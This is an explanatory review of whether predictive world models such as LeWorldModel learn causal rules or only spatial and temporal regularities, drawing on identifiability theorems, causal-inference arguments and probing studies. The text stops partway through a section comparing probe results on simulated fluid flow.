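# Do predictive world models learn causal structure or only spatial regularities? The evidence from theory, probes and ablations

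## Predictive world models and the two explanations of their success

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, often given the actions of an agent in it. Engineers build world models so that a robot or a game-playing program can test a course of action in simulation before taking it, and can reuse knowledge of how things move from one task to the next. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) uses "trajectory" for what happens in the real environment and "rollout" for a model's multi-step forecast, in which each prediction becomes the input for the next. The term "world model" covers very different designs. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) defines it by function rather than design, and requires an internal state that holds more than the current observation, changes in a way that predicts the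 future, and responds to actions.

A world model that predicts well may have learned the rules that produce events. Or it may have learned something much easier to learn, that most scenes barely change from one moment to the next and that nearby things behave alike. Prediction scores are a poor way to distinguish these two explanations. The difference matters when someone relies on the model's predictions about an unusual action, a new object or a collision.

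### How a latent world model works

Many recent world models compress each image into a vector of numbers, called the latent, and predict the next latent instead of the next image. *The Annotated JEPA* (Litman, 2026) gives the usual reason for this. Two pictures of the same object can differ in hundreds of pixels because of lighting, texture or file compression, and a model that must redraw the picture uses capacity on those differences. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a design that the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. It consists of an encoder and a predictor, trained so that the predicted latent matches the latent of what came next.

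*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, March 2026) presents a system that is a good example because it has few parts. It is trained on recorded episodes of video frames and actions, without rewards or labels. One of its test environments is PushT, a two-dimensional task in which a dot has to push a T-shaped block into a target position. The encoder, a vision transformer with about 5 million parameters, turns a frame of 224 by 224 pixels into a latent of 192 numbers. The predictor, a second transformer with about 10 million parameters, predicts the next frame's latent from the actions and the latents of the last few frames (three on PushT). The actions rescale and shift the predictor's internal activity at every layer. Each model step spans five simulator frames, so it includes a block of five actions.

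Write z(t) for the latent of frame t and ẑ(t+1) for the prediction of the next one. The prediction loss is the squared distance between forecast and outcome:

prediction loss = ‖ẑ(t+1) − z(t+1)‖²

The encoder here produces both the input and the target, and it is trained along with the predictor. The loss can therefore fall because the predictor gets better at forecasting or because the encoder produces latents that are easier to forecast. The extreme form of the second case is collapse, where the encoder maps every frame to the same latent, so the prediction is always right but the latents carry no information about the frames.

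LeWorldModel prevents collapse with SIGReg, a penalty that pushes the latents towards a Gaussian distribution. SIGReg projects a batch of latents onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the projected values along each direction depart from a standard Gaussian. The Cramér-Wold theorem justifies testing projections, since a distribution that is Gaussian along every direction is Gaussian. Latents that are all identical receive a large penalty. The full objective is the prediction loss plus λ times the SIGReg penalty, with λ = 0.1 by default.

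Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* that the SIGReg penalty prevents total collapse by forcing the latents to vary, but does not determine which information they keep. In principle, 192 numbers that track the layout of the background could satisfy the penalty as well as 192 that track the block.

To plan, LeWorldModel encodes the current frame and a picture of the goal. It then samples 300 random action sequences, rolls each one out for five steps, keeps the 30 whose final predicted latent lies closest to the goal's latent, and samples again around those. On PushT it does this for up to 30 rounds, after which the agent carries out the plan and plans again from the new frame. Maes and colleagues report 96% success on PushT.

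Other families of world model constrain the latent differently. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, sort three systems by whether they reconstruct the image and whether they train on reward. DreamerV3 does both, so its latent has to hold enough information to reconstruct the frame. TD-MPC2 trains on reward without reconstruction, so its latent can drop whatever doesn't affect reward. LeWorldModel does neither, so only prediction and SIGReg determine what its latent contains. When Maes and colleagues added a reconstruction loss to LeWorldModel, success on PushT fell from 96% to 86%, with wide variation between training runs.

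### The two explanations, stated exactly

According to the causal explanation, a model predicts well because its latent representation contains the variables that determine what happens next, and its predictor combines them by a rule that matches the environment's. If so, its predictions should stay accurate wherever that rule holds, including in situations that were rare or absent in training.

The rival explanation is that the model uses spatial regularities such as smoothness and locality. Smoothness means that values change little over small distances or short times, and locality means that the surroundings of a point are a good guide to what happens there. Both are properties of the data, whatever rule produced it, and a model can use them without representing that rule. A model that relies on them should predict well where the scene is smooth and fail where something abrupt happens.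 The persistence baseline, which forecasts that nothing will change, relies only on smoothness in time.

"Learning causal structure" is itself ambiguous, and at least three different achievements go by that name.

One is recovering the state variables, such as positions, angles and velocities. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) describe an unknown process that renders the world's hidden variables into images, and an encoder that maps the images back to numbers. The encoder has recovered the variables if these numbers match the original values, up to harmless changes such as a rotation of the axes. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider set a looser requirement, that any two moments with the same latent must also have the same true state.

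Recovering the transition rule is separate from recovering the state variables, and requires the predictor to do to the latent what the environment does to the state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider express this as a condition that encoding the result of an environment step should give the same latent as encoding first and then applying the predictor. They also show that a model can have the variables without the rule. On CartPole, a task in which a moving cart has to swing up a pole, they used the true state as the latent and added noise to otherwise exact transitions. Probes, small separate models trained to read known quantities from the latent, still recovered the state perfectly, but the reward from planning fell. Conversely, a collapsed model, whose latent is constant, meets the condition exactly but contains no information about the state.

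The most demanding achievement is predicting the effects of interventions, in which someone sets a variable from outside instead of just observing its value. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which Oh reproduces, P(y | x) is the probability of y after observing x, and P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y after setting x. If a hidden motor turns two dials together, a model can predict the right dial from the left one without error on video of them. If someone then disconnects the left dial and turns it by hand, the prediction is wrong. This example illustrates a general result that Kim restates. Without further assumptions or interventions, training on observed transitions does not identify what would have happened under other actions.

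An action input helps because the training data then contain actions along with their consequences, but how much it helps depends on how varied those actions are. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) argue in *I Act Therefore I Am* that accurate prediction does not in general imply recovery of the causal states, and they make sufficient variation in the actions' effects a key condition for that recovery. Even with rich data on pushes to the left and right, a model may not learn what would happen if someone doubled the block's weight.

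### A ball in an almost empty frame

In a video of 64 by 64 pixels, a white ball five pixels square moves two pixels to the right per frame against a black background. Between frames, two columns of the ball's pixels turn black behind it and two turn white ahead of it, so 20 of the 4,096 pixels change. Copying the last frame therefore predicts 99.5% of the next frame's pixels correctly, and predicting an empty black frame gets 99.4% right. Predicting further ahead barely lowers the accuracy of copying, which gets at most 50 pixels wrong, once the ball has moved clear of its old position.

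A better model, one that has learned free flight but has no rule for walls, can score well even on a video in which the ball bounces off the edges of the frame. It needs at least two frames of input, because a still image without motion blur contains no velocity. *Frozen in a Frame* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with pairs of rendered scenes that are identical pixel for pixel but have opposite futures. With two frames, the free-flight model is right as long as the ball is in the open. When the ball touches the right-hand wall, the model predicts that it will continue through, and gets 30 pixels wrong where copying would get 20 wrong. But a bounce happens only about once in 30 frames, so over the whole video the model gets about one pixel per frame wrong and scores 99.98% without a collision rule.

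One remedy is to compare a model with the copier. *Persistence Floors* (Surazhsky, Elovici and Brafman, 2026) does this with a score called lift, which is the model's margin over copying divided by a perfect prediction's margin. Lift is 0 for a copier, 1 for a perfect model and negative for a model that does worse than copying. It removes the credit for the black background, but it does not show whether a model predicts collisions correctly, because the free-flight model gets a lift of 0.95 by cutting the errors from 20 pixels per frame to about one.

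Latents behave similarly, even though they need not store the background pixel by pixel. Surazhsky and colleagues score predictions by the share of the latents' variance they explain. If the statistics of the data stay constant over time, copying scores 2ρ − 1, where ρ is the correlation between one latent and the next, so a correlation of 0.9 already gives 0.8. On LeWorldModel's PushT latents, they measured 0.81 for copying and 0.99 for the model, a lift of 0.96, so LeWorldModel does more than copy there. Their own navigation model scored below copying, explaining 97.94% of the variance against 99.62%. Some papers report such a baseline. *ThinkJEPA* (2026), for example, includes one that repeats the last latent for every future step, as a sanity check. But among 14 recent papers that report a prediction score, Surazhsky and colleagues found only one that measures a trivial baseline for comparison.

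SLIM, a benchmark built by Strohm and colleagues, is a close real counterpart to the ball example. In it, a small disc pushes several small objects around. Under the same random actions, 0.64% of the frame changes per model step on PushT and 0.37% on SLIM. LeWorldModel, which solves PushT, succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials on SLIM, and its rollouts were no better than copying the current latent forward. Probes could not find the disc or the objects in the latent. Strohm and colleagues argue that when so little of the frame responds to actions, an encoder can ignore the moving bodies with almost no increase in prediction loss. This failure is worse than the free-flight model's because the state variables themselves are missing from the latent.

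### Why the explanations are not simple opposites

Many physical laws are themselves smooth and local, and a model may need these regularities to find those laws, so not every use of smoothness or locality counts against a model.

Smoothness in time often follows from the law. Klindt and colleagues write down what a broad class of random processes in continuous time does over a short interval Δt:

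z′ = z + b(z)·Δt + σ·√Δt·η

z is the state now, z′ is the state a moment later, b(z) is the systematic part of the law, and the last term is random noise of strength σ. Copying, which predicts z′ = z, does well when Δt is small because the law moves the state by only b(z)·Δt in that time. The law is therefore visible only in the small change that copying misses. Shorter steps also make the law harder to detect against the noise, because halving Δt halves the systematic change but shrinks the noise by only about 30%. The time between frames therefore affects which explanation a given score can support.

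Locality also helps by reducing the number of rules a model has to consider. Suppose that the next colour of each pixel in a black-and-white world depends only on the three-by-three patch around it. There are 512 such patches, and a model whose input is limited to the patch can learn the next colour for each of them from a modest amount of video. If the model instead allows every pixel to depend on the whole 64 by 64 frame, there are 2^4096 possible inputs, a number with more than 1,200 digits. The built-in assumption of locality, an example of an inductive bias, makes the rule learnable here. The same assumption hinders learning when the law is not local, as with Newtonian gravity, which acts across any distance.

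Training on latent prediction also seems to add smoothness. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), it produced latent maps with less fine spatial variation than reconstruction alone did. Maes and colleagues noticed that LeWorldModel's successive latents followed increasingly straight paths during training, although no term in the loss rewards this. They suspect a mild "temporal collapse", since SIGReg acts on each time step separately and does not constrain the path through time, and they think the straightening may help planning. A straight path is hard to interpret, because it could be a shortcut to an easy prediction but is also the correct law of motion for a ball in free flight.

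### What would count as evidence

Several familiar results fit both explanations, including low one-step error and high reward. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found agents that earned high reward even though their latent rollouts went wrong within a few steps. In TD-MPC2, the parts trained on reward made up for the bad dynamics. Maes and colleagues found that probes can read positions from LeWorldModel's latents and that its prediction error jumps when an object teleports. These findings fit both explanations too, because latents can encode an object's position without encoding the rule that governs its motion, and a copier's error would also jump at a teleport.

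Errors that cluster where smoothness breaks down would favour the regularity explanation. A model that is excellent in free flight but no better than copying at the moment of contact has probably learned that motion continues, and little about contact. Forecasts that ignore the action also favour this explanation. Strohm and colleagues ran 32 random actions through the predictor from the same starting latent and divided the variance among the 32 forecasts by their mean squared distance from the start. The ratio was 0.67 for LeWorldModel on PushT and about 0.0004 on SLIM, where the forecasts were nearly the same whatever the action.

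Evidence for the causal explanation must come from cases where the causal rule and the spatial regularity predict different outcomes. One test adds a wall where no training video had one. A model with a general collision rule will predict that the ball bounces off the new wall, while a model that has memorised where balls usually turn will predict that it passes through. Another test runs the model twice from the same frames, changes only the action, and checks both forecasts against the simulator. Long rollouts that stay accurate through several bounces are also evidence, provided the score measures the distance between the predicted and true ball positions rather than the share of correct pixels.

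Failures on such tests are harder to interpret than successes. A model that predicts the ball will pass through the new wall may lack the collision rule, or it may have the rule but fail to detect the wall because of its encoder. A model also need not fit the same explanation in every situation. The free-flight model has the right rule for open space and none for walls, so it fits the causal explanation in 29 frames out of 30.

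## What theory says prediction can and cannot recover

Identifiability theorems state conditions under which minimising a prediction loss forces the latent to contain the true variables of the world. The loss only measures how good the forecasts are, so a low loss does not obviously require those variables. An objective identifies the variables if every solution with the lowest possible loss recovers them, up to stated symmetries such as a rotation. The theorems depend as much on assumptions about the world as on the objective, and those assumptions limit how much causal structure a theorem can cover.

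### Recovering the state from similarity over time

Klindt and colleagues proved the first such theorem for JEPAs. It concerns LeJEPA, the source of LeWorldModel's SIGReg penalty. LeJEPA has no actions or predictor. It trains an encoder to give successive frames similar latents, while SIGReg keeps the latents Gaussian.

The theorem assumes a world with N hidden variables, which an unknown and possibly very nonlinear process turns into images. The variables are independent, and each evolves without any influence from the others. Their statistics stay constant over time (stationarity). Each variable's next value is a function of its present value plus noise that does not depend on that value (additive noise). In the main case every variable has a standard Gaussian distribution and follows

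z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)·η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ is the correlation between one frame and the next.

When the hidden variables have the values z, the encoder produces the latent h(z). Training aims to minimise the average of ‖h(z′) − h(z)‖² while keeping the distribution of h(z) standard Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues prove that this loss cannot fall below 2(1 − ρ)N, and that it reaches this minimum only if h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection. A perfectly trained encoder therefore recovers all the hidden variables, although each latent coordinate may mix several of them.

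The proof rests on a comparison of correlations. Because the variance of each latent coordinate is fixed, bringing successive latents closer together is the same as raising the correlation between them. Suppose that ρ is 0.9. A coordinate that copies a hidden variable then has a correlation of 0.9 from frame to frame. Now take a coordinate proportional to z² − 1, where subtracting 1 makes the average zero. Its expected next value is

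ρ²z² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(z² − 1)

so its correlation is only 0.81. The corresponding cubic, z³ − 3z, has a correlation of 0.729. A coordinate contributes 2(1 − correlation) to the loss, which is 0.2 for the copy, 0.38 for the quadratic and 0.542 for the cubic.

Any function of a Gaussian variable with finite variance is a sum of such terms, known as Hermite polynomials, and terms of different degrees do not correlate across frames. The correlation of a distorted coordinate is therefore a weighted average of 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on. If 90% of a coordinate's variance is in the linear term and 10% is in the quadratic term, its correlation is 0.891 and its loss is 0.218, slightly above the minimum of 0.2. Any distortion raises the loss, so the best encoder is linear. The Gaussian constraint makes the coordinates uncorrelated with equal variance, and the only linear maps that achieve this are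 rotations and reflections.

In their converse theorem, Klindt and colleagues prove that among worlds that meet their three assumptions, only the Gaussian one guarantees linear recovery. For other distributions, the most predictable function of a hidden variable still rises whenever the variable rises, but it is not a straight line. An encoder could then preserve the order of a ball's positions while distorting the distances between them.

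Their experiments fit the theory. On synthetic data with up to 2,048 hidden variables, a linear function of the latents explained more than 99.9% of the variables' variance. In Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, recovery reached an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.95 when they sampled the joint angles according to the Gaussian assumptions. When they used trajectories from a trained control policy instead, a linear function of the joint angles explained at most half of the latents' variance. Those trajectories break several assumptions at once, so the experiment does not isolate the cause. Still, the guarantee may not apply to recordings of goal-directed behaviour, which are common training data for world models.

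Theorem and practice also differ in the number of latent coordinates. The proof requires the same number of coordinates as hidden variables. LeWorldModel uses 192 on PushT, while Liu and colleagues describe the physical state of that task with five numbers (the pusher's position and the block's position and angle). *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) points out that when a latent has many spare dimensions, making it Gaussian does not determine which part of it carries the true variables. In an experiment with eight hidden variables, Klindt and colleagues found that recovery levelled off when they gave the encoder more than eight coordinates, which is encouraging but not a proof.

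### What this implies for the two explanations

In the proof, the state is recoverable from the similarity between successive frames alone. Under the regularity explanation, this smoothness in time is a shortcut. But the proof implies that training a model to favor smoothness does not show that it has missed the state variables.

The theorem establishes much less about rules. In the world it assumes, no variable affects any other, so a ball cannot hit another ball and a pusher cannot move a block. Klindt and colleagues show that the encoder recovers the law of motion along with the state, but that law consists of one number, ρ. The guarantee also weakens in worlds that change slowly. They bound the recovery error by roughly the excess loss divided by 2ρ(1 − ρ), plus the square of that quotient. An excess loss of 0.01 therefore allows an error of about 0.06 when ρ is 0.9 and about 0.76 when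 ρ is 0.99. The bound is looser at 0.99 because a quadratic feature is then almost as predictable as a linear one (0.98 against 0.99). This is a worst case, and on the Gaussian Reacher data recovery was still 0.95 at ρ = 0.99. Because training favours predictable features, it can also favour a slowly changing, irrelevant background.

Klindt and colleagues add predictors only in experiments. A linear predictor closely approximated the true transition and barely changed recovery, which was 0.987 with the predictor and 0.989 without it. A neural-network predictor did equally well, but they note that an expressive predictor could compensate for a distortion in the encoder, so the proof does not cover that case. They also say that a model of how actions change the state "must still be learned".

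### Adding interactions and actions

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, extend the theorem to worlds in which variables interact and actions matter. Their state follows

z′ = Az + Ba + noise

where a is the action, the matrix A describes how the variables affect one another, and the matrix B describes what the action does. They prove that the best encoder and predictor recover the state, A and B, all in the same rotated coordinates, if two conditions hold.

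One condition is that the least predictable direction of the state must still be more predictable than any nonlinear feature could be. Suppose current states and actions explain 98% of the variance of a drifting background variable but only 81% of the variance of a ball's position. The condition then fails, because the square of the background variable could be about 96% predictable (0.98²). The encoder might do better by recording this square instead of the ball's position. When the condition fails, recovery is no longer guaranteed, but it may still happen.

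The other condition is that actions must vary even when the state is the same. Suppose the true rule for a single variable is s′ = 0.9s + 0.4a, and the controller that produced the data always chose a = −0.5s. Every recorded transition then satisfies s′ = 0.7s, so a model that uses this equation and ignores the action predicts the data as well as the true rule. But at s = 0 with a = 1, the true rule gives 0.4 and this model gives 0.

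A little variation in the actions solves this only in principle. If the variance of the action, given the state, is 0.01, then an error in the model's action coefficient contributes 100 times less to the training loss than it would for actions with a variance of 1. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that the error on untried actions can exceed the training error by a factor inversely proportional to the variation in the least-explored direction. World models trained on expert demonstrations are likely to have this problem, since experts tend to respond to similar situations in similar ways.

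*MA-JEPA* (2026) proves a related result for several agents acting at once, where each joint action selects its own matrix for updating the state. Both extensions keep the dynamics linear once the action is fixed. In Zhang and colleagues' equation, a push has the same effect wherever the block is. The theorem therefore does not cover contact, where a push moves the block only if the pusher touches it.

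### Separating mixed variables

All these theorems leave an unknown rotation. With two true variables s₁ and s₂, the latent might contain

z₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and z₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

A latent that mixes two true variables by rotation keeps all the information about them, but changing its coordinate z₁ alone changes both variables. Liu and colleagues use this kind of mixture as a counterexample to the idea that good prediction recovers individual causes. Rotating the latents and the forecasts together leaves the squared prediction error the same, and a standard Gaussian is unchanged by rotation, so LeWorldModel's objective has the same value for the mixture as for the true variables.

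This matters when someone wants to intervene on a single variable without knowing the rotation. The rotation preserves causal information, since someone who knew it could work out how to change s₁ alone. Some planning also works without knowing the rotation. Klindt and colleagues prove that a planner finds the same plan in a rotated latent if its costs are also unaffected by rotation, as the distance to a goal is.

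Liu and colleagues prove that varied actions can remove the ambiguity. They describe the world with a structural causal model, a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and some independent noise:

sᵢ(t) = fᵢ(direct causes of sᵢ at t − 1, action, noiseᵢ)

Variables can now affect one another through almost any function. The training objective rewards accurate probabilistic forecasts and latents that are as spread out as possible. If the image determines the state and the actions vary enough, every perfect solution has one latent coordinate for each causal variable. The order of the coordinates is unknown, and each may be a stretched version of its variable.

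The theorem defines "sufficiently varied" actions by their effect on the slope and curvature of the log-probability of each variable's next value. For d variables, these are 2d quantities, and the theorem requires 2d actions that change them in 2d independent ways relative to a reference action. That makes 2d + 1 actions in total, or five for two variables. With Gaussian noise, the curvature depends only on the noise variance, so actions that move an object without changing how uncertain its next position is fail the condition, however many there are. The condition is therefore hard to meet in a physical simulator, where a push usually changes the outcome but not the amount of noise.

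Liu and colleagues used this theory to build A-JEPA, a model that predicts both a mean and a variance for each latent coordinate. They matched each true variable with a latent coordinate and averaged the correlations. In synthetic worlds with five variables, this score rose from 0.857 with five action settings to 0.959 with fifty. The theorem requires eleven settings, so recovery was already fairly good below the threshold. When they hid parts of the observation, so that it no longer determined the state, the score fell from 0.958 to 0.531.

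Recovering which variables affect which was harder. Even when the matching score was about 0.96, the learned graph of causal links had an F1 score of only about 0.70 (F1 is 1 when a method finds every true link and no false ones). Most of the links in the graph were real, but other real links were missing. This is evidence that, in practice as well as in theory, a method can recover the variables without recovering the structure between them.

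The visual experiments show the mixing problem in trained models. On a simulated task in which a robot arm moves a cube, a decoder could read the state almost perfectly (R² = 0.989) from the latents of PLDM, another JEPA world model, but PLDM's matching score was only 0.485. A-JEPA scored 0.865 in the run that Liu and colleagues used to choose its latent size. In the equivalent run on PushT, it scored 0.620, so it did not fully separate the variables there.

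Two further results, both from A-JEPA on Reacher, need more caution. The model learned a link from the inner joint, which is nearer the base, to the outer joint. Changing the first coordinate in the latent moved both parts of the predicted arm, while changing the second mostly moved the outer part. This matches the arm's geometry, but the architecture allows each coordinate to depend only on itself and lower-numbered ones, so the second coordinate could not influence the first. The results are informative mainly because the inner joint ended up with the lower number, which the architecture did not guarantee.

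Liu and colleagues also trained models on three types of robot and tested them on two others. After 20 predicted steps, A-JEPA's R² was 0.91 on one new robot and 0.90 on the other, against 0.01 and 0.52 for a version of LeWorldModel of matched size. But each score measures how well a model predicts its own latents, and the comparison has no copying baseline, so part of the gap could arise because A-JEPA's latents change more slowly.

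### Using the image to identify individual variables

*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) removes the rotation without using actions. No test of the latents' distribution can detect a rotation of a Gaussian, so the method uses how the observations depend on the latents. Suppose one variable affects three observed quantities and another affects two others, for a total of five dependencies. If a rotation mixes the variables, each mixture affects all five quantities, for a total of ten. DSReg therefore searches for the rotation with the fewest dependencies. In practice, it fits local linear regressions from latents to observations and minimises the sum of the absolute coefficients.

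Zheng and colleagues prove that the exact version of this search recovers every variable, up to order and sign, if no two variables affect exactly the same set of observed quantities and no dependencies cancel by coincidence. The sets may overlap, and one may contain another, as when lighting affects the whole image and an object affects part of it.

In their tests on encoders trained from pixels, DSReg matched a rotation fitted with the true labels, while standard methods that look only at the latents left the variables mixed. When two variables had identical sets, DSReg recovered the pair but could not separate its members, as the theory predicts. This exception may matter for video, because two balls that roam over the whole frame each affect every pixel at some time, so in raw pixels their sets are identical. Separating them would require choosing other observed quantities or using information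 about motion.

DSReg only rotates the latents of a trained model, so it doesn't change the information in them. It can show which coordinate is the ball's position, but it can't add a collision rule that the predictor lacks.

### Why passive prediction leaves causes undetermined

In the theorems above, causal information comes from assumptions or from varied actions. Without either, perfect prediction is compatible with more than one causal structure. For example, two variables X and Y could be related in either of two ways. In the first, X is a standard Gaussian variable and Y = 0.8X + 0.6·noise. In the second, Y is the standard Gaussian variable and X = 0.8Y + 0.6·noise. Both produce the same joint distribution, with a correlation of 0.8, so no amount of passive data can distinguish them. But if someone sets X to 2, the average of Y becomes 1.6 in the first case and stays at 0 in the second.

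*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) relates this to the causal hierarchy theorem of Elias Bareinboim and colleagues. Under that theorem, observational data are almost never enough to answer every question about interventions. Video is somewhat more informative than a static table because a later event cannot cause an earlier one, but the order of events does not rule out a hidden common cause.

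Recorded actions can also mislead when something hidden influences both the choice of action and its outcome. Imagine that half of all roads are icy and the camera cannot see the ice. Drivers always brake early on ice and never on dry roads. On ice, cars skid 40% of the time with early braking and 80% without it, and on dry roads they never skid. In the recordings, 40% of drivers who brake early skid, and none of the others do. A perfect predictor of these recordings would make early braking look dangerous. Yet 20% of drivers would skid if all of them braked early, and 40% would if none did.

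*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) proves that better observational accuracy alone cannot remove this kind of error. One remedy is to choose some actions at random, so that they no longer depend on the hidden factor. Another is to measure the factor. The theory in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) assumes that the model has access, either directly or through its latents, to all the variables that jointly drive the predictions and the agent's goals, which is not the case in the ice example.

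### Whether capable agents must have a causal model

Other theorems start from what an agent can do. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it makes near-optimal decisions under a sufficiently large set of changes to its environment. The changes are local interventions, which set a variable to a value or transform it without reference to other variables, and random mixtures of these. The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot retrain. The closer its decisions are to optimal, the more accurately they determine the causal model.

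In their proof, Richens and Everitt extract that model from the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose, for example, that X affects Y and the agent has to guess whether Y will be 0 or 1. A lottery sets X to 1 with probability q and otherwise sets Y to 0. If setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability p, the chance that Y is 1 is qp, and the best guess changes from 0 to 1 when qp passes one half. An observer who sees the guess change at q = 0.625 can infer that p is 0.8. If Y caused X instead, the guess would change at the same point whether the lottery set X to 1 or to 0. From the agent's decisions under many such lotteries, Richens and Everitt can reconstruct the causal graph and its probabilities for all the variables that affect the agent's success.

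Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace changes to the environment with a wide range of goals. Their agent sees the full state of a finite environment and pursues sequences of up to n sub-goals. On every such goal, its chance of success is at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible. They prove that the agent's choices then determine each transition probability P to within

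√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method has the agent choose between two goals and infers from the choice which one is more likely to succeed. For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when n is 51 and 0.05 when n is 201. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered accurate probabilities on average, even though the trained agents failed completely at some goals.

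Richens and colleagues also show the limits of this result. An agent that is optimal only for goals one step ahead need not have learned the transition probabilities. Even the full transition function may not determine whether X causes Y or Y causes X within a single time step. Adapting to a changed environment therefore requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the original one.

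### What the agent theorems imply for a model trained on prediction

The 2024 theorem applies directly to forecasting, because Richens and Everitt treat a prediction as a decision that does not affect the outcome, with accuracy as the reward. A video model that stayed accurate under every local intervention would have to contain a causal model of whatever affects its accuracy. But ordinary training gives evidence only of accuracy on the training distribution, which is a much weaker condition than accuracy under every local intervention.

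The free-flight model of a bouncing ball has a near-perfect score, but it would fail as soon as someone moved a wall into the ball's path, so the 2024 theorem does not apply to it. An agent that planned with this model would fail at any goal that requires a bounce, so the 2025 theorem does not apply either.

It would therefore be circular to argue that a world model must be causal because robust agents have causal models, without first showing that the model is robust. Richens and Everitt conclude that if the training data do not determine the causal model, no training method can guarantee robust behaviour from those data alone. In the example with X and Y, both worlds produce the same training data, so a forecaster that is right about interventions in one world must be wrong about them in the other.

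The best argument for training on prediction alone is that videos from many environments contain many of the changes that the 2024 theorem requires, so large datasets are not passive in this simple sense. A model with low error across all these environments can rely less on shortcuts. Richens and Everitt make a similar argument about agents trained across many domains, and they expect robustness to a smaller set of changes to require some causal knowledge, though not a complete model. The survey *World Models* (2026) leaves open how much causal structure sufficiently rich and diverse data can provide. The answer probably depends on what varies in the data. For example, if the walls were in different places in different videos, a model could not simply memorise where balls turn around.

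## What probes and surprise tests show in trained models

The identifiability theorems describe perfectly trained models under assumptions that real training rarely meets. To find out what an actual model has learned, researchers decode known quantities from its latents, measure how its prediction error changes on impossible events, or alter its internal activity and look at the effect.

### Probes and their controls

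To probe a model, researchers freeze its weights and run it on recordings for which they know the true state. They then train a second model, the probe, to predict one quantity from the latent, and score it on other recordings. A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of the latent's coordinates, so a high score means that the quantity can be read almost directly from the latent. A probe with hidden layers can also recover quantities that the latent encodes nonlinearly, but it does more of the computation itself.

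A high probe score means little without controls. One control shuffles the targets, so that each latent is paired with the state from some other moment. If a probe still scores well, something is wrong with the test. Another control probes an untrained encoder with the same architecture but random weights. Random weights scramble an image without erasing it, so a probe can often recover a good deal of information from the encoder's output. Probing the raw pixels shows what was readable before any network processed the image. When Klindt and colleagues probed image encoders for 17 properties of photographs, their two controls, a randomly initialised network and a random linear map of the pixels, both scored well below every trained encoder.

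In simple environments, the untrained encoder can come much closer to the trained one. Fang (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision*, trained a small world model on an agent moving randomly through an empty grid, then probed its latents for the direction the agent was facing. The probe's accuracy was 0.647, compared with 0.25 for guessing. But an untrained encoder reached 0.547, so training accounts for only about a quarter of the margin over guessing. An earlier version of the paper's abstract gave 0.677 for the trained model, which would raise that share to about 30%.

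Some quantities are also too easy to decode to be informative. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two models of Atari games. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 discrete tokens and uses a transformer to predict the next ones, while DIAMOND generates the next frame by removing noise. In Breakout, a linear probe of IRIS read the paddle's position with an R² of 0.999, but so did a probe of the raw pixels. The ball's horizontal position is a better test, because IRIS scored 0.85 on it and raw pixels scored −1.31 (a negative R² is worse than always guessing the average). But little of the 0.85 comes from learning to predict, since the part of IRIS that compresses single frames already gives 0.83 and the transformer adds only 0.02. Zhang's random-network control scored below −1 on every quantity, including the paddle, so it probably understates what random weights preserve.

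### What probes find in LeWorldModel

On PushT, Maes and colleagues found that linear probes of LeWorldModel's latents give predictions that correlate with the true values at 0.974 for the pusher's position, 0.986 for the block's position and 0.902 for the block's angle. A probe with hidden layers raises the correlation for the angle to 0.990. The latents clearly contain the state, but it is uncertain how much of this is due to training. They report neither a shuffled-target nor an untrained-encoder control, and random weights might also preserve the position of a coloured shape on a plain background.

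Probes recover velocities much less accurately than positions. On a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, linear probes score 0.997 on the cube's position but only 0.095 on the arm's joint velocities (0.386 for probes with hidden layers). This is unsurprising because the encoder receives one frame at a time. LeWorldModel has to compute motion in the predictor, from several latents, and these probes don't examine the predictor. *Delta-JEPA* (2026) gets closer to the dynamics with probes that predict the change in state from the change in latent between two steps, but these probes still test the encoder.

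Being able to read the state from a model's latents also does not guarantee good planning. In Two-Room, a simple navigation task, probes recover the agent's position with a score of 0.996 from both LeWorldModel and PLDM, yet PLDM plans better. Maes and colleagues suggest that LeWorldModel's predictor or the planning procedure is responsible, since the information in the two models' latents is equally good.

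### A control trained on the wrong physics

Comparing a trained encoder with an untrained one shows how much training adds. It doesn't show whether the gain depends on the true rule, because training on almost any video might improve an encoder. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (Modgil, 2026) addressed this by comparing three models using simulated two-dimensional fluid flow, with criteria fixed before the test data were opened. One JEPA learned to predict the simulated flow. A second learned from the same starting fields, but these evolved under an arbitrary linear rule that fluids do not follow. A third model learned from still frames, with no information about time, by giving similar latents to shifted, rotated or mirrored copies of the same frame.

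Modgil then probed all of them on real flow. The table gives the R² of linear probes for enstrophy (the overall strength of the swirling), the number of vortices, and viscosity, which the probe had to predict from two successive frames.

| Quantity | Untrained | Real flow | False rule | Still frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enstrophy | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Number of vortices | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
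| Viscosity | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

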